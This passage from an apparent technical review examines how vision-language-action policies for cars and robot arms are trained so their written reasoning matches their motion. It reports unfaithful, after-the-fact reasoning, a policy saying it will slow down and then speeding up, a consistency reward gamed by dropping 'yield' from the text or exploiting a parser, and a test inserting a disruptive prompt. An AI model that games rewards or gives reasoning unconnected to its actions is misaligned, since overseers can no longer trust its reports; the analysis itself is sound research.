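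The choice of planner mattered even more than the wording. When the researchers used only the lane-changing planner, which handles turns and junctions poorly, the error rose to 3.60 metres. Reasoning that accurately explains a bad decision is still bad training data. All these errors are distances from the planner's path in tests where the model did not control the car, so they show how well the model imitates the planner rather than how well it drives.

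### Faithful labels and the policies trained on them

Gao and colleagues describe their reasoning text as tied to the action "by construction". That is true of the planner but not necessarily of the student, because supervised fine-tuning uses only the observation, the text and the motion. If a hindsight labeller happened to write the same sentences as the planner, the training data would be identical, and so would the student, even though the planner's text came from its calculation and the labeller's from a guess.

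The student can also still predict the path without using its text. In the red-light example, its input includes the previous two seconds, when the car had already slowed from 6.1 to 4.3 metres per second, so it could continue the braking from that alone. Text from which the path can be calculated makes the student more likely to use it, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Careful labels do not guarantee that a policy's reasoning matches its actions. After supervised fine-tuning on Chain of Causation data, NVIDIA's model scored 0.62 out of 1 on a check of whether its text and trajectory described the same behaviour, and the company turned to reinforcement learning to raise the score. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that removing the written rationale from two driving policies, while keeping the images and the car's past motion, barely changed their trajectories, and it calls the rationale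 "functionally decorative". That test does not isolate the effect of label quality, so better labels might still make a policy rely more on its text.

Gao and colleagues measured only trajectory error, so their results don't show whether the student uses its text. This would be easier to study in their setup than with recordings of people, because researchers could remove a red light from the simulation, rerun the planner, and see how both the reason and the path should change. They could then compare the student's answer with a known correct one.

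## Joint losses for text and motion

Most reasoning policies learn from the supervised loss described earlier, which adds the error in the text to the error in the motion. Wu and colleagues give each part a weight when they train their robot arm:

L = λ_text · [−log p(z* | o)] + λ_act · [−log p(a* | z*, o)]

where z* and a* are the demonstrated text and motion, and the two weights are positive and add up to 1. Raising λ_text brings the policy's wording closer to the annotators', and raising λ_act brings its motion closer to the demonstrator's. No choice of weights adds a penalty for disagreement, since the gradient changes both text and motion but pulls each towards its own demonstration.

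### What the sum leaves out

A policy that copied every demonstration perfectly would be as consistent as its labels. When a policy makes mistakes, however, the loss does not penalise an error more for contradicting the text. Suppose the demonstrated text is "stop at the line", and the demonstrated car is 4, 7, 9 and 9 metres along the road after one, two, three and four seconds. One policy predicts 3, 6, 8 and 8 metres, so the car stops a metre early. Another predicts 4, 7, 9 and 11 metres, so the car crosses the line. The squared errors add up to 4 in both cases, so a squared-error loss ranks the two paths equally, although only the second contradicts the text.

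The loss does favour reading the text when the text settles something the observation leaves open. Suppose half of all drivers behind a slow cyclist wait and half overtake, and each label names what the driver did. A policy that reads the label can predict the choice with certainty, for an action loss of 0. A policy that ignores it can do no better than even odds, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. In general, the most a policy can save by reading the text is

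H(a | o) − H(a | z, o) = I(a; z | o)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the motion, and I is the information the text adds to what the observation already gives. At a crossing where every driver brakes for the pedestrian, I is zero. Car A, which reads its text, and Car B, which ignores it, then have exactly the same loss.

Even the instruction a person gives the robot may improve a policy only slightly. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained on images alone had an average success rate of 44.6% on 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for one that also received the instruction. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image was almost enough to identify the task.

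The motion step also learns from the annotators' text, but after training it has to use text the policy generates. If the policy writes "the road is clear" when a pedestrian is ahead, the training data probably never paired that sentence with such an image, so the loss has not determined whether the motion should follow the text or the camera images.

Wu and colleagues treat alignment between text and motion as a separate objective and explain why developers can't just add it to the sum of the text and motion losses. Whether a motion achieves what the text describes depends on events in the physical world, which gradients can't pass through. Someone or something also has to judge whether the outcome matches the meaning of the text.

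### Gains from text the policy never writes

The text loss can also improve the motion because both terms train some of the same weights. Chen and colleagues tested three explanations for why reasoning text helps robot arms. Learning to write it might improve the network's internal representations, it might give the network easier steps to learn first, or the extra tokens might give the network more computation. They trained a policy for each explanation and tested the best ones from simulation on a real arm.

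| Training | Writes reasoning in use | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Text, then action, in every example | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Dropout: the same, with the text missing from some examples | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Pre-training: text alone first, then actions alone | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding: text as an input but not a target, and sometimes missing | No | 70.3% | Not tested |
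| Co-training: text in half of each batch, actions in the other half | No | 69.3% | Not tested |
| Meaningless filler tokens instead of text | No | 63.4–63.9% | Not tested |

In simulation, the dropout policy matched the full reasoning policy without generating any text. Filler tokens made the policy worse, so extra computation does not seem to explain the benefit of reasoning. Scaffolding differs from dropout only in having no loss on the text, and it scored about six points lower. Co-training had a text loss but never combined text and actions in the same example, and it scored only 1.9 points higher than training on actions alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network learned the two tasks with largely separate weights.

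On the real arm, writing the text still helped. The dropout policy scored 17 points lower than the full policy and more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The simulated benchmark has only 90 tasks, so its reasoning varies little and a network can probably learn it without writing it out. The gap on the real arm suggests that the motion depended on the text there, although the two policies were also trained differently.

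Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, combined three jobs in one policy, with a tag in the prompt to select between them:

L = 0.25 · L_act + 0.5 · L_think + 0.25 · L_follow

The weights are the probabilities of drawing each kind of example. In "act" examples the policy moves without writing, and in "think" examples it writes its reasoning and then moves. In "follow" examples it moves after receiving the reasoning and the image but not the task. When the robot runs, it normally uses "act". On the LIBERO benchmark of simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 92.1% to 93.7%. On a real arm with 320 demonstrations, success was 63%, compared with 41% for OpenVLA. The advantage disappeared on LIBERO when both methods started from a model already trained on a large amount of robot data.

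The "follow" examples come closest to training the motion to obey the text. With the task hidden, only the text tells the policy which object to pick up, so the mutual information between action and text given the observation, I(a; z | o), is large, and ignoring the text raises the loss. The policy did learn to use text supplied from outside, since in some of the harder simulated tasks it succeeded more often when a program with access to the simulator provided the reasoning for its movements. But it did about as well without writing its own reasoning as with it, so a policy can learn to follow text without needing it to perform the task.

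Both studies compare policies that differ in several ways. The two reasoning policies that Lu and colleagues trained differ only in whether the action expert can read the text. Both use the loss

L = L_flow(a) + λ · L_token(z, ã)

L_flow is the flow-matching loss on the motion. L_token is the next-token loss on the reasoning text z and on ã, a tokenized copy of the motion that the language model learns to predict as an auxiliary task. In TacitVLA, the expert has no access to the text, but the text loss still changes the language model's representation of the scene, which the expert uses.

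| | No reasoning | Expert reads the text | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on LIBERO-Plus, a test with altered scenes | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Score in simulated driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Driving scenes with an at-fault collision | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Driving scenes with any collision | 16.1% | 16.9% | 15.6% |

Nearly all of the gain in the first two rows remains when the expert can't read the text. The at-fault collisions suggest that reading the text might help in a few dangerous scenes, but the two reasoning policies differ by only about five scenes out of 441, and the policy that reads the text has more collisions in total. A six-point rise in a driving score therefore shows only that the labels were useful in training.

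### Contrastive losses

Other losses target the correspondence itself. A contrastive loss turns each text and each motion into a vector and trains the vectors so that true pairs are more similar than mismatched ones. For motion a_i in a batch of pairs, it is

L_i = −log [ exp(s(a_i, z_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(a_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over all the texts in the batch, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. This loss is known as InfoNCE. Its symmetric version also compares each text with all the motions and averages the two losses.

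For example, a batch might contain two texts, "brake" and "keep speed", with a temperature of 0.2. If the braking path has a similarity of 0.8 with "brake" and 0.4 with "keep speed", the fraction is e⁴/(e⁴ + e²) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training on the second case raises the braking path's similarity with "brake" and lowers its similarity with "keep speed".

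The formula counts every other text in the batch as a mismatch. If two cars in the batch brake for pedestrians and are both labeled that way, the loss pushes each path away from the other's label, even though that label also describes it accurately. Random batches also contain mostly easy contrasts, such as braking against turning left, and a model can learn those without learning to distinguish "slow down" from "stop".

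The gradient's effect depends on where the developer applies the loss. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss to train a separate scoring model, so at this stage it changes neither the policy's text nor its motion. The scorer combines the camera image and the motion into one vector and compares that vector with the text. Training adjusts the layers that process the motion and combine the inputs, while the image and text encoders stay frozen.

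*Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) instead adds a symmetric contrastive loss to the policy's own training, alongside the flow-matching loss. The contrastive gradient changes the policy's internal representation of the trajectory, but the text in each pair is the instruction, not reasoning the policy has written. *Alignment-Guided Flow Transformer for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Learning* (2026) compares several pairings during policy training. Matching actions with text gave a success rate of 70.2% and matching actions with images gave 71.6%, while matching text with images helped less. A better representation of the action could explain both of the first two results, which is a reason for caution about the text result.

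LinkVLA, a driving model in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), learns to produce language from a trajectory as well as a trajectory from language, using one shared vocabulary for words and trajectory points. The trajectory-to-language loss trains the text directly and can affect the motion through shared weights. It may help the model connect "gentle left" with the corresponding curve. However, it also trains the model to describe a motion that already exists, which is the skill a policy would need to rationalise its actions.

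### Preference losses

A scorer like the one Wulff and colleagues trained can rank a policy's own outputs, which the standard joint loss never compares. A preference loss then makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one. They use a version called SimPO:

L = −log σ( r(z_c) − r(z_r) − γ ), with r(z) = (β/|z|) · log π(z | x)

Here z_c is the chosen text, z_r is the rejected text, x is the input, π is the model that writes the text, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Dividing by the length |z| keeps short texts from scoring higher merely because they are short. The margin γ sets how much higher the chosen text should score than the rejected text, and β scales the difference.

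Suppose β = 2, γ = 0.5, and the log-probability per token is −1.0 for the chosen text and −0.8 for the rejected one. Then r is −2.0 for the chosen text and −1.6 for the rejected one, the bracket is −0.9, and the loss is 1.24. If training moves the log-probabilities to −0.7 and −1.2, the bracket rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

Wulff and colleagues applied this to a robot arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table. One model, Gemma 3, turns a goal such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line" into a short instruction for the next push. A second model, SmolVLA, takes that instruction, the overall goal, the camera image and the arm's position, and produces eight steps of motion. The researchers first trained each model separately on human captions and demonstrations. They then sampled several pairs of instruction and motion for the same scene, scored them, and used the highest-scoring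 pair as the chosen example and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The preference loss updated only Gemma, so it changes the text directly and the motion only through the instructions SmolVLA receives.

| | Supervised training only | After preference training | SmolVLA given the human caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the human caption (ROUGE) | 0.405 | 0.300 | – |
| Similarity in meaning (BERTScore) | 0.984 | 0.980 | – |
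| Mean absolute error of the motion | 0.164 | 0.163 | 0.158 |

The wording moved away from the human captions while the motion stayed almost the same. Wulff and colleagues consider this a good result because the preference stage needed no new captions, although the scorer had learned from human captions. They did not report how often the instruction and the motion matched before and after that stage, so the experiment does not show whether the method achieved its main aim.

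The last column shows that giving SmolVLA the correct human caption instead of Gemma's reduced the error by only 0.006, far less than the spread of about 0.04 in the results. Either Gemma's instructions were good enough, or the motion did not depend much on them. The predicted motions also had a cosine similarity close to zero with the demonstrated ones, which suggests that SmolVLA was a weak policy with any instruction.

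In a car, updating only the text could train the policy to write "brake" less often. Suppose the motion model brakes only half the time when it is given "brake" but always keeps its speed when it is given "keep speed". If the scorer judges only whether the motion matches the text, it will prefer "keep speed" more often, and preference training will make the policy write "brake" less. The scorer of Wulff and colleagues also receives the image, which could offset this if it has learned that "keep speed" is wrong for a scene with a pedestrian.

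### Writing text and motion together

In a policy that writes from left to right, the motion can depend on the text but the text can't depend on the finished motion. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *dVLM-AD*, remove this order with masked diffusion. Their driving model starts from a form with blanks for the objects in view, an explanation, the intended behaviour and the waypoints, and fills the blanks over several rounds. During training, the developers hide a random set M of the tokens in these fields, and the model predicts them from everything still visible:

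L = −(1/|M|) · Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens, o), summed over the hidden tokens i in M

One example may hide the words "slow down" and show the waypoints, while another may do the reverse. The gradient therefore changes both text and motion, training each to fit the other. The model still learns this fit from demonstrated pairs, which GPT-4.1 labelled when given the car's future path.

To measure consistency, Ma and colleagues use fixed rules to convert the predicted waypoints into a behaviour, then compare it with the behaviour the model wrote. They weight the score so that a model can't do well by always writing "keep lane" and "keep speed". Their comparison model generates its output from left to right and was trained on the same driving data in the same stages.

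| Agreement between behaviour and trajectory | Left to right | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (ordinary city driving), speed | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| nuScenes, steering | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Waymo (rare and difficult scenes), speed | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| Waymo, steering | 85.9 | 85.7 |

The large gain is in speed on the difficult scenes. In one example, both models write "slow down" behind another car. The left-to-right model places its own car at 1.2, 2.5, 4.7, 8.1 and 12.8 metres, which means it is speeding up, while the diffusion model stops its car after 1.3 metres. The two models started from different pretrained networks, so diffusion may not account for the whole difference.

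Having the model fill in a form introduces its own errors. When the form had exactly five blanks for the steering behaviour, the model wrote "right lane change", the longest phrase available, in 43% of cases, and average agreement on the Waymo scenes was only 36.4. Adding a token that ends a phrase early raised agreement to 80.1. The form also makes the model less sensitive to bad prompts. When the researchers inserted a command to keep reasoning until the output limit, agreement fell from 71.5 to 40.7 for the left-to-right model, but only from 80.1 to 76.6 for the diffusion model, which fills in the form.

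This procedure does not require the model to complete the explanation before the path. If the waypoints settle first, the model can fill in "slow down" because the path slows, and the agreement score is the same as if the words had come first. The reason it gives for slowing down could still be an afterthought.

### Checking reasoning with a second model

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, train a robot policy whose reasoning consists of vectors that it never turns into words. Their method therefore has no loss for agreement between text and motion, but it does have a related check. A second copy of the policy, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, receives the first copy's reasoning and has to predict the demonstrated motion from it:

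L = L_flow + L_latent + 0.1 · L_verify

L_flow is the first copy's own motion loss, L_latent keeps the reasoning vectors in a common format, and L_verify is the second copy's error. Because the second copy's weights only follow the average, the gradient of L_verify changes the reasoning but not the motion part that reads it. The policy averaged 64.0% success on a test with altered objects, positions, wording and tasks, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, the policy it was built on. Without the check, success fell when objects had moved or the task had changed.

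A developer could apply the same check to written reasoning by giving one policy's sentences to another policy and measuring how well the second one drives. But the second copy here also receives the camera images and the instruction, so it may predict the right motion without using the reasoning. A text version would have to withhold some of that information, as the "follow" examples in hybrid training do, for good driving to be strong evidence that the sentences helped.

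## Rewarding correct actions and task success

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrated text if the reward depends only on the action or its result. This approach assumes that reasoning which leads to better actions will earn higher rewards and become more common, so nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like.

### What an outcome reward selects

The premise holds only if the motion depends on the text. For a given scene, the value of a text z is the average reward of the motions the policy produces after writing it:

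V(z) = Σ p(a | z, o) · R(a), summed over the possible motions a

On average, training makes a reasoning text more probable if its expected reward is above the policy's mean for that scene. If the motion doesn't depend on the text, every text has the same expected reward, so on average the reward doesn't make any of them more probable.

Suppose a policy like Car B, which ignores its text, is still learning to brake for pedestrians. It produces four outputs for one scene, and each output that brakes gets a reward of 1.

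| Text | Motion | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brake for the pedestrian" | Brakes | 1 | +0.5 |
| "The road is clear" | Brakes | 1 | +0.5 |
| "Brake for the pedestrian" | Drives on | 0 | −0.5 |
| "The road is clear" | Drives on | 0 | −0.5 |

Each text gains as much probability as it loses, and only braking becomes more likely. Real groups are rarely this balanced, so a false sentence can also become more likely just because it accompanied a good motion.

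The reward in the second row also makes braking more likely after the words "the road is clear", so a policy that often writes bad text can earn more by learning to ignore it. If the motion does depend on the text, the reward favours any words that lead to braking. "Red light ahead" would work as well as "pedestrian ahead", even on a street with no traffic lights. Text and motion can even contradict each other under such a reward. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving policy only to reduce trajectory error, and it wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

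### Rewarding a path drawn on the image

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkAct*, wanted a reward that did not tie training to a particular simulator. Their reasoning model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, looks at an image, writes its reasoning and then lists eight points that trace the gripper's path across the image. The reward compares this visual plan with the path that detection software found in the recorded video:

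r = 0.9 · (0.5 · r_goal + 0.5 · r_traj) + 0.1 · r_format

The goal reward r_goal falls as the squared distances between the predicted and recorded start points and end points grow. The trajectory reward r_traj compares the whole paths, allowing for differences in timing, and r_format checks the layout of the output. Image coordinates run from 0 to 1, so a plan that starts in the right place but ends half an image width from the recorded end point has a goal reward of (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. If the distance between the paths is 0.3, the trajectory reward is 0.7, and the total is 0.81 when the format is correct. "Goal completion" here means that the drawn path ends in the right place, even if no robot finishes the task.

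Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 295,000 supervised examples. They then used reinforcement learning on 12,500 paths from videos of robots and people, plus about 30,000 questions with rewards for correct answers. They then froze this reasoning model and trained a separate action model by imitation, giving it the image, the instruction and the internal representation of the visual plan. The action model is not trained on the reward, and the reasoning text can affect it only through the plan.

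They tested the system on LIBERO and on SimplerEnv, another set of simulated manipulation tasks.

| | SimplerEnv | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline action model, no reasoning model | 45.5% | 76.8% |
| Reasoning model after supervised training only | 56.4% | 79.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards for answering questions only | 56.9% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without the trajectory reward | 59.2% | 82.1% |
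| Reinforcement learning without the goal reward | 59.1% | 81.7% |
| Full method | 60.1% | 84.4% |

Reinforcement learning added 3.7 points on SimplerEnv and 5.3 on LIBERO. The two path rewards account for about 3 points of each gain. On SimplerEnv, most of the improvement over the baseline came before reinforcement learning began.

Huang and colleagues' evidence about the text consists of examples. In one, the robot drops a box, the model writes that the box has fallen and plans a path back to it, and the robot picks it up again. The text fits the recovery, but the model's video input also showed where the box had landed, and they did not test the policy with the text removed or altered. When they varied how often the model reasons, success on LIBERO stayed between 83.7% and 84.6% whether it produced a new plan every 25 steps or every 100, so the action model probably relies mostly on the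 camera from moment to moment.

### Rewarding the right action tokens

Better answers to questions about robot scenes do not reliably make a better robot policy. In *RoboAlign*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) built policies on several vision-language models, and the model with the highest reasoning scores produced the policy with the lowest success rate. They therefore based the reward on motor commands.

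They also started from Qwen2.5-VL. Supervised fine-tuning used 2.28 million examples, including 400,000 that pair a robot image with action tokens. The tokens come from FAST, a method that compresses a chunk of motion into a short sequence. Other examples taught the model to reason before answering questions. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to reason before producing action tokens, using 12,800 examples from BridgeV2, a dataset of robot demonstrations. The reward is

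r = (r_format + k/m) / 2

where m is the number of tokens in the demonstrated action and k is the number the model reproduces before its first error.

In one example, the instruction is to move an orange cloth to a burner, and the demonstrated tokens are 486, 265, 268, 116 and 269. Before reinforcement learning, the model produced 266, 709, 268, 116 and 269. The last three are correct, but the first is wrong, so k is 0 and the reward is 0.5, all of it for format. If the first two tokens had been right and the third wrong, the reward would have been (1 + 2/5)/2 = 0.7. After training, the model reproduced all five tokens and scored 1.

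The reasoning also changed. The earlier text was a plan to approach the cloth, grasp it and move it to the burner, while the later text described aligning the gripper and then closing it. This is the kind of change to expect if the premise is true, but the five correct tokens would have scored 1 with either text.

Kim and colleagues built the final policy by freezing the model and training a new action head that takes the model's internal state as input. They tested the policy on LIBERO, on CALVIN (simulated chains of five tasks) and on a real robot arm.

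| | LIBERO success | CALVIN, average tasks completed in a row | Real-arm success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL | 73.9% | 2.16 | 32.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 78.7% | 1.89 | 55.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.8% | 2.57 | 66.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.5% on LIBERO is measured against the original model. The gain over the supervised stage is 8.1 points, or about 10%.

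Two other rewards also improved the same supervised model's success on LIBERO. A reward for choosing the right movement in words raised success to 83.6%, and a reward for drawing the gripper's path raised it to 85.1% with only about half as many training examples. Supervised training on 12,800 examples of reasoning and actions lowered success to 67.7%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to forgetting and to poor transfer from BridgeV2 to LIBERO.

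At least part of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to come from a better internal representation. In a test with the newer Qwen3-VL, a simple classifier predicted which of 32 stages of a task the robot had reached, using the model's internal state after it received only the image and the instruction. Reinforcement learning raised the classifier's accuracy from 43.2% to 69.8%. Kim and colleagues did not apply the action reward to a model that writes no reasoning, so their results do not show whether the improvement required written reasoning.

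### Rewarding the finished task

*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 2.9-billion-parameter policy that writes a short reasoning text before each chunk of ten steps. The policy was trained first on 273,465 LIBERO frames with machine-written reasoning, then in simulation. At the end of each simulated episode, it received a reward for task success and a small one for correct format, but none for what the text said.

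Every token in an episode gets the same advantage. An episode of 200 steps contains 20 texts and 1,400 action values (seven per step), all of which share one result. If the policy writes "pick up the soup" but reaches for the butter, it isn't penalized for the mismatch as long as the task succeeds.

Yin and colleagues propose two conditions that reasoning must meet to help a robot. The first, decoding alignment, requires the model to generate text and actions in the way that suits each. Their decoder generates the text one token at a time, then produces all 70 action values of a chunk in parallel. The table shows LIBERO results after supervised training only.

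| | Without reasoning text | With reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, the starting model, with one token stream | 85.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepThinkVLA's decoder | 92.7% | 96.8% |

Adding text lowered success by 4.2 points with the old decoder and raised it by 4.1 with the new one. The decoder clearly mattered for this model, but calling the condition necessary is too strong, because Zawalski and colleagues' policy generated its reasoning and actions in one stream and still outperformed the policy it was built on.

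The second condition, causal alignment, is that the text must contribute to task success. Yin and colleagues say this requires training on outcomes. Reinforcement learning raised success from 52.5% to 59.3% on RoboTwin 2.0, a harder set of two-armed tasks. It made almost no difference on LIBERO (96.8% to 97.0%), where there was little room to improve, or on LIBERO-Plus (79.0% to 79.1%). A real robot reached 45% success across three tasks with supervised training alone, because the researchers considered trial and error on the hardware unsafe.

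A version of the policy retrained without text at any stage scored 92.7% on LIBERO before reinforcement learning with the outcome reward and 93.8% after it. Training with text therefore helped, but its advantage fell from 4.1 points before reinforcement learning to 3.2 points after it.

### Whether the reward made the text matter more

The main evidence for causal alignment comes from a test in which Yin and colleagues restricted the simulated arm's joints so that the same plan required different movements. They also ran the policies with the text masked by placeholders.

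| | Normal joints | Restricted joints | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no text | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| Supervised only, with text | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| Supervised only, text masked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, with text | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, text masked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

Yin and colleagues call the supervised policy's text "fake reasoning", pointing out that the policy lost about as much as π0-FAST. After reinforcement learning, the policy lost less, but masking its text made it lose more again. They conclude that the reward had turned the text into a working plan.

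However, masking also hurt the supervised policy. With restricted joints, it lowered performance by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning and 3.8 points after. By this measure, the policy relied on its text about as much before the outcome reward as after it. The reward improved the masked policy by 8.3 points and the unmasked one by 7.8, so the gain remained when the policy could not read its text, as one would expect if the reward mainly taught the policy to move better.

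The text still affects task success. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with random content under normal conditions, average success fell to 85.1%. In the LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share one scene and differ only in what the robot should do, it fell to 60.2%. They suggest that the policy follows the text when it is coherent and otherwise relies on visual input. Later results are also mixed. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, recovered 47.8 points of success on LIBERO-Goal by giving the policy correct reasoning alongside a corrupted instruction, whereas Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found that correcting a policy's mistaken reasoning left task success largely unchanged.

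Yin and colleagues also checked the wording of 1,000 texts that the policy generated after reinforcement learning. Nearly all (99.9%) mentioned an object from the task or scene, and 38.2% explicitly linked the goal or the scene to the next step. These automatic checks detect certain kinds of words, so a text that says the gripper is holding the butter can pass even when the gripper is empty.

### When the reward has no reasoning to build on

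*VLA-Thinker* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of success and format reward for a policy that can zoom in on part of the image while it reasons. The starting model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 91.0% of LIBERO trials. Supervised training on reasoning examples raised this to 95.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 97.5%. Without the supervised stage, reinforcement learning lowered success from the original 91.0% to 88.2%. The reward could refine reasoning the policy had already learned, but it did not produce useful reasoning from scratch.

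The policy's responses also became shorter during reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer unnecessary zooms. Shorter responses make the robot faster, but a success reward does not encourage the policy to keep a sentence that only a human supervisor needs. If a car brakes equally well without writing "pedestrian ahead", the warning can disappear without lowering the reward.

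### Evidence from language models

Language models allow a more direct test of the premise, because researchers can cut off the reasoning at any point and ask for the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this with Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, before and after training that rewarded correct answers. After training, the reasoning affected the answer less in 19 tasks. In 17 tasks, a second model given only the reasoning became less likely to reach the answer it gave when it also had the question. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

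Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning, and as few as 64 examples per task made a large difference. The robot policies described here already have a supervised stage, although their training text did not always demonstrate how to choose a motion. The other was to add either measure to the reward, which improved both without reducing accuracy. For robots, training could reward the policy when cutting its text short changes its motion. That would directly reward dependence on the text, but it would also reward a policy that braked because it had written "red light ahead" on a street with no traffic lights.

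## Rewarding a match between the stated decision and the trajectory

A policy rewarded for task success can write "yield" and drive on without losing reward, as long as the drive ends well. A consistency reward addresses this by rewarding the policy when its trajectory carries out the decision in its text. Software describes the trajectory in words, finds the decision in the text, and compares the two, so the calculation doesn't require judging how good the driving was.

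### How Alpamayo-R1 scores a match

In *Alpamayo-R1*, the first step converts the predicted trajectory into a sequence of meta-actions, each a momentary change in speed or steering. The speed meta-actions are gentle and strong acceleration, gentle and strong deceleration, keeping speed, stopping and reversing. The steering meta-actions are going straight, steering left or right, steering sharply left or right, and reversing to the left or right. One driving decision usually takes several meta-actions. For example, a left lane change involves steering left, then briefly right to straighten the car, then going straight.

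Next, a parser searches the reasoning text for a decision from the fixed set used in the Chain of Causation labels. Hand-written rules then compare that decision with the meta-actions for speed and steering. The reward is 1 if both fit the decision and 0 otherwise. It is also 0 if the parser can't find a decision from the set, so "stay alert near the crossing" gets a reward of 0 whatever the car does.

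Suppose the text is "yield to the pedestrian and keep the lane". A path that slows and stays in its lane should earn 1. A path that slows but drifts into the next lane earns 0, and so does one that accelerates towards the pedestrian, even though the latter is worse.

NVIDIA combines this reward with two others. For the reasoning reward, a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 receives the latest camera images, the dataset's label and the policy's text, and grades the text from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the text gives the same behaviour and causes as the label, a 3 means that the behaviour is roughly right but the reasons are incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 0 means that the text is unrelated to the label or contradicts it. NVIDIA argues that a model may be poor at explaining driving scenes but still good at judging explanations. The grader compares the text with what the human driver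 did. It does not receive the policy's trajectory, which may differ from the human's.

The trajectory reward covers the motion alone:

r_traj = λ_L2 · ‖x_pred − x_expert‖² + λ_coll · C(x_pred) + λ_jerk · J(x_pred)

Here x_pred and x_expert are the predicted and human paths, C is 1 if the predicted path hits an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and J measures jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes. All three terms grow as the path gets worse, so the weights λ must be negative for the sum to work as a reward.

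Generating and grading several outputs per scene takes a lot of compute, so NVIDIA uses only some scenes. It favours those where the policy's probabilities for its outputs match the rewards least, and mixes in a similar number of random scenes.

### What each reward changed

NVIDIA tested the rewards on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on Chain of Causation data. The figures below come from the most likely of six outputs for each scene.

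| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the text's grades rose sharply, but the text matched the motion less often. NVIDIA attributes this to the model becoming fluent and overconfident without connecting its words to its driving. The design of the grader suggests a simpler explanation. It rewards text that agrees with the human driver's decision, but nothing trains the path to change with the text. Before training, a policy might write "keep speed" beside a row of cones and keep its speed, which is wrong but consistent. After training, it may write "slow for the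 cones" and still keep its speed, so the text is now correct but no longer matches the motion.

Adding the consistency reward raised consistency from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered the trajectory error by 0.27 metres. The reasoning grade stayed at 4.5, so the text presumably still described what the human driver had done, and much of the adjustment was likely in the motion. The reasoning reward seems to have kept the text from changing to fit a bad path, since the grader would have scored such text lower. None of the four runs used the consistency reward without the reasoning reward.

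The consistency reward alone did not reduce the rate of close encounters, which was 5.8% before NVIDIA added the reward and 6.2% after. That small increase may be noise. The rate fell to 3.7% when NVIDIA added a safety reward that penalises dangerous or physically implausible paths.

The 0.85 score is also limited evidence, because it measures the same kind of rule-based match that the policy was rewarded for. A policy that exploited a loophole in the parser would score just as well as one that had learned to match its trajectory to its stated decision. A match also does not show that the text influenced the trajectory. Later tests on released Alpamayo models examine that influence by editing the text.

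### When the text gives way

Under GRPO, a policy can improve its score on a match reward by changing its words. Suppose the only reward is for consistency, a pedestrian is on a crossing, and the policy produces four outputs. Two say the car will yield and two say it will proceed, but all four trajectories drive on. In a second group, one of the "yield" outputs brakes.

| Text | First group | Reward | Advantage | Second group | Reward | Advantage |
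|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yield" | Drives on | 0 | −0.5 | Brakes | 1 | +0.25 |
| "Yield" | Drives on | 0 | −0.5 | Drives on | 0 | −0.75 |
| "Proceed" | Drives on | 1 | +0.5 | Drives on | 1 | +0.25 |
| "Proceed" | Drives on | 1 | +0.5 | Drives on | 1 | +0.25 |

In the first group, the mean reward is 0.5 and the update makes "proceed" more likely. None of the outputs include braking, so none can be rewarded for it. The policy becomes more consistent by no longer saying it will yield.

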